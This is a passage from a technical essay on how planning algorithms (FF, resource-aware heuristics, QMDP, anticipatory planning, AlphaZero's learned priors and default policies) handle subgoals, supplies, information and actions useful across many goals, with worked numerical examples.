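If a rule applies in a fraction $f$ of tasks, saves $s$ units of search when it does, and takes $c$ units to check every time, it is worth keeping only if

$$fs>c$$

This condition can favor rules that serve many goals. Suppose checking a rule takes as long as examining 30 sequences. A rule that saves 200 sequences in one task out of ten saves 20 on average, so the planner is better off without it. A rule that saves 40 sequences in every task is worth keeping. This small benefit is enough because the rule is useful so often, just as a small payoff was enough in the ten-goal example.

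But checks add up when a planner stores many rules, and they cancel the savings soonest on small tasks. With three moves at each step and a goal four steps away, the planner examines 120 sequences without a subgoal and 24 with one halfway, which saves 96. Checking three stored subgoals to find the right one uses up 90 of those 96. With four to check, planning takes longer than it would without subgoals. The model from Correa and colleagues has no such limit because it doesn't count the effort of choosing a subgoal from the set.

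A rule's value also depends on what the planner already has. *COMPOSER*, a later approach to the utility problem, defines a rule's benefit as the change it makes to a particular planner. A second subgoal close to the first may add checks and save almost nothing, even if it serves many goals.

In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) questioned some of the evidence that reusable routines help. Their agent learned by trial and error to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms. After 20 attempts, one version was given the doorways as subgoals and replayed its stored experience to learn routines for reaching them. It then improved sharply. Another version replayed its experience the same number of times without creating routines, and it improved just as much. Jong and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments may have credited subgoals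 with the benefit of replay.

They then gave an agent the doorways as subgoals from the start and had it learn how to reach them while learning the main task. It did much worse than an agent with no subgoals. They attribute this mainly to poor exploration early on, because the unfinished routines did not seem to be the cause. Solway and colleagues had given their agent finished doorway routines, and it learned faster than one without them. Even a well-placed subgoal may help only once the agent has good routines for reaching it and a sensible way of deciding when to use them. However, both experiments tested learning through experience, whereas a planner with an accurate map can explore mentally.

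### On the way and off it

The doorways, the bottlenecks and the train station save effort because they lie on or near the routes to many goals, so the planner would pass them or come close anyway. A stockpile off the planner's route lacks this advantage. The warehouse at the end of the lane has a betweenness of zero whatever is in it, and the corners of Solway and colleagues' grid were similarly out of the way.

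A subgoal can save planning effort even if it is slightly off the shortest route. *A space of goals* describes a mountaineering technique for poor visibility called "aiming off", in which walkers deliberately head to one side of their destination. Walkers looking for a bridge in fog might aim for the riverbank well to the left of it, so that when they reach the water, they know to turn right. The detour makes the walk a little longer, but it is worthwhile because they no longer have to steer precisely or guess which way the bridge lies. It also still takes them most of the way to the bridge.

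None of the experiments offered people a stockpile as an option. Correa and colleagues asked for a location along the way, or a subgoal for a particular trip, and both questions steer people towards places on the route. Visiting a location also didn't give people anything, such as money or a tool, that would have made later trips shorter. The questions about teleportation and the bus stop come closest to asking about a general-purpose asset, but people received the asset for free and only had to decide where to put it.

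A state can include what the planner is carrying, so something can be "on the way" without being a physical place. Suppose shop E is locked and the key is in the warehouse. Every successful plan for getting into E then includes having the key, however far the warehouse is from the street. If all five shops use the same key, having it is a bottleneck for all of them. Similarly, cash is on the way for a man whose errands all take him to stalls that refuse cards. The research on subgoals gives some support to considering such resources, because most plans fail without them.

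Betweenness gives much less support for favoring resources that would help only slightly, because it counts a state only when the shortest plan goes through it. If the man's shops all take cards, the shortest plan for each errand leaves out the cash machine, so the machine's score is zero even if cash would be slightly convenient everywhere. Unlike in the ten-goal example, small benefits for many goals do not add up to a high score.

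Correa and colleagues' rule of subtracting run-time from reward could in principle favor fetching a map from a kiosk two steps off the route. The map would be worth the detour if it cut the run-time of later planning by more than the detour added. But their model can't represent the map, because its search algorithm works the same way wherever the planner has been.

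## How planning programs treat resources, information and open options

Unlike a person, a planning program has code that determines which actions it examines. Most of these programs guide their search with a heuristic that simplifies the problem. The simplification often removes facts that make goal-general actions useful, such as that fuel runs out or that the planner doesn't know which shop is open.

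### Fuel that never runs out

FF, short for Fast-Forward, was the most successful fully automatic planner at an international competition in 2000. In *The FF Planning System*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2001) describe each action by the facts it requires, makes true and makes false. To estimate how far a state is from the goal, FF plans as though actions never made anything false, a simplification called the delete relaxation. This makes planning much easier, as removing the walls does in johnswentworth's maze, so FF can compute a relaxed plan at every state it evaluates. It uses the number of actions in that plan as its estimate of the distance.

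Suppose a loaded van is at a depot and its customer is two roads away. Driving each road uses one unit of fuel, and the tank contains one unit. The only pump is at the depot and adds one unit per use. The shortest real plan has four actions: refuel, drive to the junction, drive to the customer and unload. In the relaxed problem, driving requires a unit of fuel but doesn't use it up, so the same unit is enough for both roads. The relaxed plan leaves out refueling and has three actions.

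FF also uses the relaxed plan to decide which actions to examine. Let $G_1(S)$ be the facts that the relaxed plan needs after its first step from state $S$. An action $o$ is "helpful" if it is possible now and makes at least one of those facts true:

$$H(S)=\{\,o \mid \text{pre}(o)\subseteq S,\ \text{add}(o)\cap G_1(S)\neq\emptyset\,\}$$

Here $\text{pre}(o)$ is what the action requires and $\text{add}(o)$ is what it makes true. At the depot, the relaxed plan requires the van to be at the junction after one step, so driving there counts as helpful and refuelling does not. FF's main search prunes refuelling without evaluating the state it leads to. The remaining action strands the van at the junction with an empty tank, and the search fails. FF then restarts with a slower search that examines every possible action and finds a plan that includes refuelling.

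If the tank had been empty, FF's relaxed plan would have started with refuelling, because the van couldn't have moved without fuel. The relaxed plan leaves refuelling out when the tank has some fuel but too little for the delivery, even though every successful plan for this delivery includes it. Since the relaxation omits this necessary step, it will also omit refuelling that would only be convenient.

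Still, pruning this heavily usually helps. In one large factory-scheduling task, the 637 states FF reached had 523,030 possible next states, and helpful actions led to only 7,663 of them, about 1.5%. Hoffmann and Nebel tested FF with and without the rule on 20 kinds of problem. The table gives average running times in seconds for six of them, with the slower backup search disabled and each unsolved task counted as 150 seconds.

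| Problem | All actions examined | Only helpful actions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule (assigning jobs to machines) | 141 | 14 |
| Logistics (trucks and airplanes) | 111 | 12 |
| Grid | 99 | 12 |
| Mystery (deliveries with limited fuel) | 86 | 86 |
| Briefcaseworld | 116 | 150 |
| Bulldozer | 16 | 141 |

The rule did harm in the last two problems because it pruned every solution to some of the tasks. In Briefcaseworld, moving a briefcase moves everything inside it, so a real plan has to take objects out along the way. In the relaxed problem, an object still counts as being at its destination after the briefcase has carried it past, so the relaxed plan never unpacks anything.

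The Mystery tasks are closest to the van example. FF solved 13 of the 30 competition tasks even with its backup search, while another planner, Unpop, solved those 13 and four more. Hoffmann and Nebel attribute FF's failures to dead ends, for example when an important vehicle runs out of fuel.

### Keeping account of supplies

In *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2003), Hoffmann extended the relaxation to quantities such as fuel and money by ignoring every decrease. *A Hybrid LP-RPG Heuristic for Modelling Numeric Resource Flows in Planning* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2014) describes how this distorts a planner's estimate of what must be produced. In Settlers, a competition problem about building up an economy from timber, stone and ore, two units of each resource are enough for any single use except building a ship. A relaxed plan can use the same units repeatedly, so once the planner has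 two of each, no relaxed plan produces more unless a ship is needed. In another example, the goal is to move a unit of timber elsewhere. The relaxed plan builds a cart out of the only unit and then loads that same unit onto the cart.

The relaxation can also make a useless resource action look attractive. In the relaxed problem, taking timber from a pile doesn't shrink the pile, so loading one unit onto a cart and unloading it again seems to produce a second unit.

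An earlier planner, described in *SAPA*, partly corrects for shortages. If the relaxed plan consumes $c$ units and produces $p$, the planner has $s$ units, and one action can produce at most $\Delta$, it adds this many actions to its estimate:

$$\left\lceil\frac{c-p-s}{\Delta}\right\rceil$$

For the van, this is (2 − 0 − 1)/1 = 1, which raises the estimate from three actions to the correct four. Refuelling now looks like progress, because it brings the estimate back down to three. But Coles and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't add any particular action to the relaxed plan, so actions that produce a resource, such as refuelling, still don't count as helpful. A planner that combined this correction with FF's pruning would therefore never consider refuelling, even though it would choose to refuel if it did.

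Coles and colleagues instead have the planner balance its accounts. If a plan uses action $a$ a total of $C_a$ times, and each use changes the quantity $v$ by $\delta(v,a)$, the final quantity is

$$v'=v+\sum_a C_a\,\delta(v,a)$$

and it must stay within its limits. With one unit in the tank, $R$ uses of the pump and $D$ roads driven, the van ends up with $1+R-D$ units. If the planner also knows that the van must drive both roads, then $D=2$ and $R$ must be at least 1, so the pump enters the relaxed plan. Coles and colleagues found that including some unavoidable steps of this kind can make the guidance more accurate. Their method also coped with larger problems where the exchange of resources was central.

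In *Resource-Constrained Planning*, Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller (2012) studied problems where the planner can't replace the resources it uses. They measured scarcity by $C$, the supply divided by the minimum needed. A truck that has 12 units of fuel and needs at least 8 has a $C$ of 1.5. On 450 problems with limited fuel, money or energy, planners that used the relaxation did well when supplies were plentiful and very badly as $C$ approached 1. A later version of the planner from Coles and colleagues also did poorly, and solved none of the problems about rovers with limited energy.

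Nakhost and colleagues' planner, Arvand2, relies less on the heuristic. It takes random walks through the possible actions and applies FF's estimate only at the end of each walk. It can start a new walk from any point on its current path, so one wasteful step doesn't have to ruin the search. It can also restart from partway through an earlier promising attempt. When $C$ was close to 1, Arvand2 solved more problems than nearly all the other planners tested, often at least six times as many.

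Random walks choose from all the possible actions, so they would sometimes try refuelling. But Nakhost and colleagues removed the recharging action from the rover problem to keep the supply fixed, so their experiment tests only how well planners conserve a resource. The extra exploration also hurt performance on 14 standard kinds of problem, where Arvand2 solved 51% of the tasks, against 66% for the version without the two new techniques. Restarting walks partway along the path caused the loss, while the other technique, reusing earlier attempts, helped slightly.

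Other planners represent supplies exactly. In *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (2021), the planner heads for a refilling point when its supply is too low to continue safely, then resumes its mission. The algorithms' running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, so tracking supplies exactly can be feasible. But the planner has no general preference for a full tank and continues its mission when it has enough fuel to complete it.

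### Information that arrives for free

Planners often don't know the exact state of the world. They can instead keep a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state. The standard model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, and solving one exactly usually takes far too much computing. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut known as QMDP. The planner first solves an easier problem in which it can always see the state, which gives a value $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$. It then averages those values over its belief $b$:

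$$Q(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after a single step.

Suppose the man with six errands knows that only one of two key cutters is open, and that each is equally likely to be the open one. They are each 10 minutes away, in opposite directions. A two-minute phone call would tell him which is open, so calling first takes 12 minutes. If he guesses, he needs 10 minutes half the time and 30 minutes the other half, for an average of 20.

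With QMDP, he compares calling with walking for one minute towards either shop. Walking would leave him 9 minutes from one shop and 11 from the other. Since QMDP assumes he would then know which shop to head for, walking scores 1 + 10 = 11 minutes on average, while calling scores 2 + 10 = 12. Walking scores one minute less than calling wherever he is on the road, so he never calls.

QMDP doesn't count the call's information as a benefit because it assumes that every action brings the same information. Under QMDP, a half-minute call would beat walking, at 10.5 minutes versus 11, but so would standing still for half a minute.

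Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, analyse the losses from such shortcuts. They consider actions that provide information but would never be part of the best plan for a planner with complete information. They prove that if the information is worth more than the resources the action uses, the shortcut loses at least the difference. Finding out which key cutter is open takes the man 2 minutes and saves him 10 on average, so he loses 8 by taking the shortcut.

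In one of their examples, a drone searches for a car on a grid of nine squares. Climbing carries twice the penalty of moving to the next square, but it shows where the car is. A drone that already knew would fly straight to the car, so planning for a known location never includes climbing. In their other example, which is less convincing, an agent must open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can listen first. Under the QMDP formula, listening scores 99 and opening a door scores 50, so QMDP would listen, but for the same bad reason that the man would stand still.

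Planning over beliefs corrects this. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, treat the belief as the state, so an action that changes only the belief can still bring the planner closer to its goal. *DESPOT* (2016) describes the search as a tree with a branch for every action and every observation that might follow. The planner uses Bayes' rule to update the belief after each observation. The phone call has two branches, one for each answer, and both leave a walk of 10 minutes. The planner makes the call because the total is then 12 minutes, compared with 20 otherwise.

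Planning for observations is difficult because it makes the tree much larger. If each move on the eight-step route to the station and beyond could also produce one of two observations, the 6,561 full-length sequences would become 1,679,616 paths. A planner with limited computing therefore has a good reason to use QMDP, even though it undervalues information. In *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Zhang and Liu propose a compromise in which the planner assumes that an oracle will tell it roughly where it is. The less the oracle reveals, the more accurate the plan can be, but the more computing it takes.

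Sutton and Barto note in their lecture slides *Partial Observability* that QMDP can't produce policies that act to gain information but can still work surprisingly well. Arora and colleagues explain that such shortcuts do well when actions already worth taking also bring the needed information. If the man had to pass one of the key cutters on his way to the pharmacy, he wouldn't need to call to find out whether that key cutter was open.

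### Somewhere else to go

Keeping options open is often useful because the first plan might fail, so a planner that ignores failure has little reason to do it. FF-Replan, which Arora and colleagues put in the same family as QMDP, assumes each action has one fixed outcome and uses FF to make a plan. If an action has a different outcome, FF-Replan plans again from the resulting state.

Suppose a courier can reach a shop in 10 minutes by ferry or 12 by road. One time in ten, the ferry breaks down in mid-river and the courier is stuck until after the shop closes. The road has two bridges, so if one is shut the courier can use the other. A planner that assumes the ferry will work takes it, and fails one time in ten. Replanning after a breakdown doesn't help, because the courier can't get off the ferry. The planner also gives no value to the second bridge, because it assumes the first is always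 open.

If a breakdown caused only a five-minute delay, the ferry would take 10.5 minutes on average and be the better choice. Assuming one outcome therefore works well when mistakes are easy to undo, and it saves the planner from working through every possible failure.

Mobility heuristics reward open options directly by scoring a position on how many legal moves the player has. They are an obvious choice for general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without expert advice. The program can count legal moves whatever the aim of the game.

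In Othello, having more legal moves is a real advantage, because a player with few may have to make one that lets the opponent take a corner, and the opponent can keep a disc there for the rest of the game. The number of legal moves can be misleading in checkers. A player must capture when a capture is available, so someone who is about to take three pieces may have only one legal move. In a version of checkers where the first player to lose all their pieces wins, keeping many moves available can mean holding on to pieces the player should give away.

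Different legal moves may also lead to nearly the same result. In the left-or-right example from Turner and colleagues, an agent using a mobility heuristic would go right, where nearly all the actions lead to the same end state. In the ten-goal example, ranking actions by counting moves would give no weight to the present goal.

### Tasks that haven't arrived yet

The planners described so far work on a single task. *Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) describes a household robot that receives tasks one at a time. When the robot has to clear a plate from the dining table, putting it on the desk is quickest, but putting it in the kitchen sink makes it easier to wash later.

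Their robot looks for the final state $s'$ with the lowest total cost, counting both the present task and one future task $\tau'$:

$$\min_{s'}\Big[V_{s'}(s_0)+\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,V_{\tau'}(s')\Big]$$

The first term is the cost of getting from the present state $s_0$ to $s'$, a state in which the present task is complete. The second is the average cost of the next task from $s'$, weighted by how likely each task is. Suppose the robot can put the plate on the desk at a cost of 4 or in the sink at a cost of 6. Washing it later will cost 8 from the desk and 2 from the sink, and other tasks aren't affected. The sink costs 2 more now and saves 6 if washing comes next, so it is better when the chance of washing coming next is above one in three. A planner that considers only the present task chooses the desk whatever that chance is.

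Calculating the second term exactly would mean planning for every possible next task, so Dhakal and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to estimate it. They tested the method in 32 simulated worlds where the robot moved blocks between colored regions. Each world had 20 to 25 possible tasks and 100 sequences of ten tasks. In some runs, the robot could also rearrange the blocks before the first task arrived.

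| Planner | Average cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Present task only | 827.8 | |
| Present task and next task | 785.1 | 5% |
| Present task only, after preparation | 779.0 | 6% |
| Present task and next task, after preparation | 735.9 | 11% |

Anticipating later tasks takes extra effort at first. In one illustrated sequence, the robot moves a block that is in the way a little farther than the first task requires, so that it doesn't have to move the block again for the second task. The 5% saving is an average over all ten tasks and already accounts for this kind of extra effort.

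The figures for preparation are more favorable because the robot's objective doesn't count the cost of preparing. For the robot that looks ahead, preparation saved about 49 units per task, or 492 over ten tasks. Preparation would have been a net loss if it had cost more than those 492 units, which is about 60% of the cost of an average task. Running more tasks might not change this much, because the robot that looked ahead gradually tidied its world even without preparation, and by the tenth task its costs were close to those of the robot that had prepared.

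The robot also considers fewer goal-general actions than its objective would justify. To save computing, it first finds the lowest-cost plan for the present task, then considers only other places to put the objects that plan moves. It might choose the sink for the plate it is already carrying, but it never considers a separate trip to tidy a bowl. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) applies the approach to larger, home-like settings. The robot still looks only one task ahead, and the paper describes the expected cost of that task as often too hard to compute while the robot is working.

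A planner that has no task yet can also move to a planning centroid. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022), which credits the idea to Pozanco and colleagues (2019), defines this as a reachable state with the lowest weighted average cost to a set of possible goals. If $h^*(s,G)$ is the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$ from state $s$, and $w_G$ is the weight of that goal, a centroid minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}} w_G\,h^*(s,G)$$

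Suppose a van waits on a street with five shops, A to E, and is equally likely to have to go to any of them. It should wait at the centroid, C, where the average distance to a shop is 1.2 steps, compared with 2 at A. But if more than half of the orders come from E, the centroid is E, even though E is at the end of the street and lies on no route between other places. The centroid therefore depends on which goals are likely, unlike a count of legal moves or a measure of how many routes pass through a place.

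Moving from A to C takes two steps and saves an average of 0.8 steps on the next trip. The move is worthwhile if the van has nothing else to do. If the order has already arrived and the van only has to read it, going to C first will usually waste time.

### One more visit to the pump

Suppose instead that the van has two units of fuel, enough to reach the customer. If another order follows, it will need two more units to get back to the depot, and having someone bring fuel would count as 10 actions. Refuelling twice before leaving takes 2 actions, so it is worthwhile if the chance of another order is above 20%.

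| What the planner takes into account | Empty tank | One unit | Two units, and perhaps another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed plan, with FF's pruning | Examines the pump | Prunes it | Prunes it |
| Fuel accounts for this delivery | Includes it | Includes it | Leaves it out |
| Fuel accounts and the next task | Includes it | Includes it | Includes it if the chance is above 20% |

With one unit of fuel, FF prunes an action that its goal requires, because the relaxation ignores fuel consumption. With two units, the fuel accounting is correct, and stopping at the pump is a detour for this delivery. Only a planner whose objective includes the next task would benefit from stopping there, and it must also include the stop among the plans it evaluates. The robot from Dhakal and colleagues would not do this, because it varies only where it puts the objects it is already moving.

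## How learned priors decide which actions a search examines

FF's designers wrote its rule for choosing which actions to examine, whereas AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), learns its rule from experience. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's neural network, which takes a position and outputs a learned prior, which gives each move a probability, and an estimate of how the game will end. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for the champion program Stockfish, yet it lost none of their 100 games. A search this selective depends heavily on its prior, and a goal-general action with a low prior may never get examined.

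### How the search picks an action

AlphaZero plans by running simulations. As *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains, each simulation starts from the current position, follows moves through the positions already explored until it reaches a new one, and then uses the estimate for that new position to update every move along the way. At each step, the simulation takes the action with the highest score:

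$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the action's average value in the search so far, and $P$ is its prior. $N$ counts the simulations that have passed through this position, $n$ counts those that took this action, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that grows as the search goes on and shrinks each time a simulation takes the action.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1, $c$ is 1.5 and the leading action has a $Q$ of 0.6. The search has not yet tried another action, so that action's $Q$ starts at 0, as in the account of AlphaZero by Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. If we ignore the leader's own bonus, the search first tries the new action when

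$$1.5\,P\sqrt{N}>0.6,\quad\text{or}\quad N>\frac{0.16}{P^2}$$

This happens after about 2 simulations with a prior of 0.30 and about 400 with a prior of 0.02. Counting the leader's bonus makes both waits longer, increasing them to 5 and about 466 simulations if the leader has a prior of 0.68 and has received every simulation so far.

The $\sqrt{N}$ in the bonus is a rule of thumb. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) contrasts it with an older, better-founded rule whose bonus grows only with $\sqrt{\ln N}$. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of that rule with a prior, where the bonus is $c\sqrt{P\ln N/(1+n)}$. The table shows when each rule would first try the new action, using the same constant and again ignoring the leader's bonus.

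| Prior of the untried action | Simulations before AlphaZero's rule tries it | Simulations before the logarithmic rule tries it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 64 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 9 million |

The exact figures matter less than how steeply they rise, because anyone using the logarithmic rule would probably choose a different constant. Under either rule, a prior of 0.02 is so low that a planner that can run only 50 simulations would never try the action.

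A search can also try a better action and still not choose it. Suppose the action with a prior of 0.02 turns out to be worth 0.7, more than the leader. Every later simulation goes to it, but AlphaZero picks the move with the most visits, and the leader already has 400. The better action catches up only after about 800 simulations in total, which is all AlphaZero had for each move in training. Grill and colleagues list this delay among the reasons AlphaZero performs poorly when it can run few simulations. They also show that the prior's influence fades roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a long enough search can recover from a bad prior.

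A planner with limited computing still does better with this kind of guidance than without it. In an experiment in *Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025), a search had to find 16 separate clusters of high-reward solutions. It visited 30,754 states when it selected branches at random and 20,816 when it used AlphaZero's rule. That rule also uses values found during the search, so the prior accounts for only part of the reduction.

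### What the prior learns

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each search, training shifts the prior toward the share of simulations that each move received. The prior therefore reflects how earlier searches divided their simulations, which were guided by earlier versions of the prior.

This can push an action out of consideration. Suppose the action with a prior of 0.02 is worth 0.5 and the leader is worth 0.6. The search first tries the action after 400 simulations and has visited it 8 times by the end of 800, or 1% of the total. If the network learns this share exactly, the prior falls to 0.01. The next search of a similar position would then need 1,600 simulations to try the action even once, twice as many as it runs. Preferring the leader was correct, but if the action later becomes the better one, the search will miss it unless the network can detect the change from the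 position.

During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors of the moves available in the current position so that its searches sometimes try unlikely ones. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this noise can make an accurate prior worse.

An example with three actions shows the danger of small search budgets. The actions have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are worth 0 and the third is worth 1. A planner that examines only the two most probable actions gets 0, whereas drawing an action at random from the prior, without searching, would get 0.2 on average. A useful detour could easily be like the third action, valuable but with too low a prior to be examined.

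*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a chess program on limited computing. Searches that use little computing and mostly return the move the network already ranks highest can produce many positions while teaching the network little about which moves to consider. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) adds that errors in the prior and the value estimates carry over into the searches that produce the next round of training data. Extra training signals brought the program closer to perfect play, especially in the game Chomp. This suggests that the usual training loop was part of the problem.

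### Training on values

To fix this, Danihelka and colleagues change both how the search picks candidates and what the prior learns from them. Their planner draws candidates at random without repeats, favoring actions with higher priors. In the three-action example, two draws include the valuable action 49% of the time. If the planner then chooses between them by the values it finds, it gets about 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for following the prior and 0 for examining only the two actions with the highest priors.

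With a larger budget, the planner repeatedly drops the weaker half of its candidates. Given 200 simulations and 16 candidates, it divides about 50 simulations among all 16, another 50 among the best 8, then 50 among the best 4 and 50 between the last 2. Even a candidate with a low prior therefore gets about three simulations.

Training then raises an action's prior if its value was above average and lowers it if its value was below average, however many visits it had. Untried actions count as average, so they aren't penalized for being untried. The change made a large difference when the search ran few simulations. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns the rules of the game, failed to learn Go on a 9×9 board when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the modified version learned with 2. On the full-size board, with 400 simulations, the modified version did at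 least as well as the original.

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes more recent methods that keep the halving procedure only to divide simulations among the first moves. They compute the final policy from the values the search found, but the division still determines which actions the search evaluates.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, take account of how reliable each value is. They treat the current policy as a prior and multiply each action's estimated advantage over that policy by

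$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much advantages are expected to vary and $\sigma^2$ measures the uncertainty of this estimate. With $\tau^2=1$, an apparent advantage of 0.4 counts as 0.32 if $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, but only 0.1 if $\sigma^2$ is 3. This improved the method from Danihelka and colleagues in both chess and 9×9 Go. It may be harder on some goal-general actions. The benefit of saving money or keeping an option open often depends on many later steps, which makes it hard to estimate, and a planner that discounts uncertain estimates will stay closer to what it already does.

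All these methods make a search more likely to examine neglected actions, whether or not those actions serve many goals. But they estimate an action's value only for the present goal, so they don't favor actions that would also be useful for other goals.

### Frequency of use and average value

As the ten-goal example shows, a prior trained on past choices can rank actions very differently from cached values, which seem to bring options to people's minds.

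The general action has the highest average value, 3 compared with 1 for each specific action. Suppose a planner has searched well many times for each goal, and its prior records only how often it chose each action. For each goal, it always chose the right specific action, worth 10, over the general action, worth 3. Each specific action therefore has a prior of 0.1 and the general action has a prior of 0, so the planner never proposes the general action even though its average value is the highest.

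The ranking changes if the specific actions sometimes fail to be available. If each is missing three times in ten, the planner falls back on the general action 30% of the time. The general action's prior is then 0.30, and each specific action's is 0.07. More generally, if the general action is the best choice on a fraction $r$ of occasions, it has the highest prior when

$$r>\frac{1-r}{10},\quad\text{or}\quad r>\frac{1}{11}$$

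With ten goals, the general action only has to be the best choice slightly more than 9% of the time. With a hundred goals, 1% is enough, because each specific action is so rarely the best one.

Learned priors support the view that goal-general actions rank high, but on narrower grounds than average value does. An action with small payoffs across many goals gets no prior if another action is always better. But an action that is sometimes the best choice for many different goals can easily outrank every goal-specific action. A step that many plans require, such as fetching the key that opens all five shops, also gets a high prior, even though having the key has no value in itself.

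AlphaZero's own prior gives a little more weight to a close second-best action, because it counts simulations as well as final choices, and such an action gets some of the simulations. It also covers only one goal. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so a move with a high prior in chess had proved useful for winning at chess. Researchers had to train a prior across tasks to find out what it learns from many goals.

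### Policies that cannot see the goal

One way to do this is to train an agent on many tasks along with a default policy, which proposes actions without knowing which task the agent has. Teh, Bapst and colleagues (2017), in *Distral*, and Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, reward the agent for doing its task but penalise it for departing from the default policy. In the version from Galashov and colleagues, the agent maximises

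$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t-\alpha\,\text{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big]\Big)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ discounts later steps, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent's policy $\pi$ can see the goal and the default policy $\pi_0$ cannot. The KL term measures how far apart they are, by averaging $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the agent's actions. If the agent always takes an action to which the default policy gives a probability of 0.5, the term is 0.69. If the default policy gives it a probability of 0.01, the term is 4.6. (Distral also rewards agents for varying their actions, so that they keep exploring.)

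The agent and the default policy learn together. Only the penalty depends on the default policy, and it is smallest when the default policy gives high probability to whatever the agents actually do. Suppose that from a certain spot, six of ten equally common goals call for going forward and four for turning left. If the default policy goes forward with probability $p$, the average log-probability of the agents' actions is

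$$0.6\ln p+0.4\ln(1-p)$$

This is highest at $p=0.6$, so the best goal-blind policy copies the average of the goal-specific ones. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) compares this to picking a task at random and then acting as an expert in that task would. The average gives more weight to tasks that more often lead to the present situation.

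Since this is an average of choices, it inherits the gap between frequency and value. In the original ten-goal example, the best default policy never takes the general action. An agent that pays the penalty then avoids the action too, because its best policy multiplies the default probability by a factor that grows with the action's value:

$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

No value can rescue an action whose default probability is zero, although a trained network rarely gives exactly zero.

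If the specific actions are missing three times in ten, the default policy gives the general action a probability of 0.30 and each specific action 0.07. When the right specific action is available, the agent still prefers it as long as the penalty $\alpha$ is below about 4.8. Above that, the agent takes the general action more often, even though it is worth 3 and the specific action is worth 10.

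### What the default policies learned

In a simple test, Teh and colleagues put an agent in two rooms joined by a corridor, with goals in random places. Their default policy learned to keep the agent moving along the corridor in the direction it was already going, which is useful for any goal in the other room. Agents trained with this policy learned much faster than agents that learned each task separately. On eight three-dimensional mazes, the method also learned faster and reached higher scores than three standard methods.

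The advantage depended on how much the tasks had in common. On eight varied games of laser tag, some of which required jumping, the method was not significantly better than training a separate agent for each game.

Galashov and colleagues tested simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged walker. A default policy learned to walk using information only about the body. The agent followed this policy closely between targets and departed from it near each target, where the agent had to stop and turn. In another test, on 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world, the agent had 648 possible actions. A default policy that received no input, and so learned only how often the agent used each action, moved forward 70% of the time and backward 10%. Agents trained with this default did better than agents whose default treated all 648 actions equally.

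That gain disappeared when the researchers gave the agent a smaller, hand-picked set of actions. The default policy had been narrowing down the candidates. Default policies also made little or no difference when the agent had a simple body or received frequent rewards for progress.

These policies support the idea that a planner can learn to favor actions that serve many goals. But walking, going forward and continuing along a corridor are part of the direct route to nearly every goal in these worlds, so they require no detour, like the stations and doorways that made good subgoals. None of these experiments rewarded an agent for a detour to collect something that might be useful on a later task, so they didn't test whether a default policy would learn to take one.

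### When the prior can see the goal

One objection is that a planner need not withhold the goal from its prior. Tirumala and colleagues note that if the default policy had all the agent's information, the best default policy would be an exact copy of the agent. It would not need to average over goals. If the prior is given the man's destination, the pharmacy, it can propose going there and leave out the cash machine.

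In the ten-goal example, each specific action is missing three times in ten. A prior conditioned on the goal, but not on which actions are available, gives 0.70 to the right specific action and 0.30 to the general one. A prior not conditioned on the goal still gives 0.30 to the general action, but only 0.07 to the right specific one. Conditioning on the goal here therefore moves the right specific action ahead of the general one without lowering the general action's prior. A prior conditioned on both the goal and the available actions would give any probability to the general action only when the specific one was missing.

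A network can receive a goal as input without having learned which actions achieve it. When a goal is unlike anything in training, the network has little basis for favoring one specific action, and its output may be close to an average over the goals it was trained on. Tirumala and colleagues describe the default policy as sensible behavior for when the task is unknown. *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same situation, in which an agent learns skills on one set of tasks and then uses them on another.

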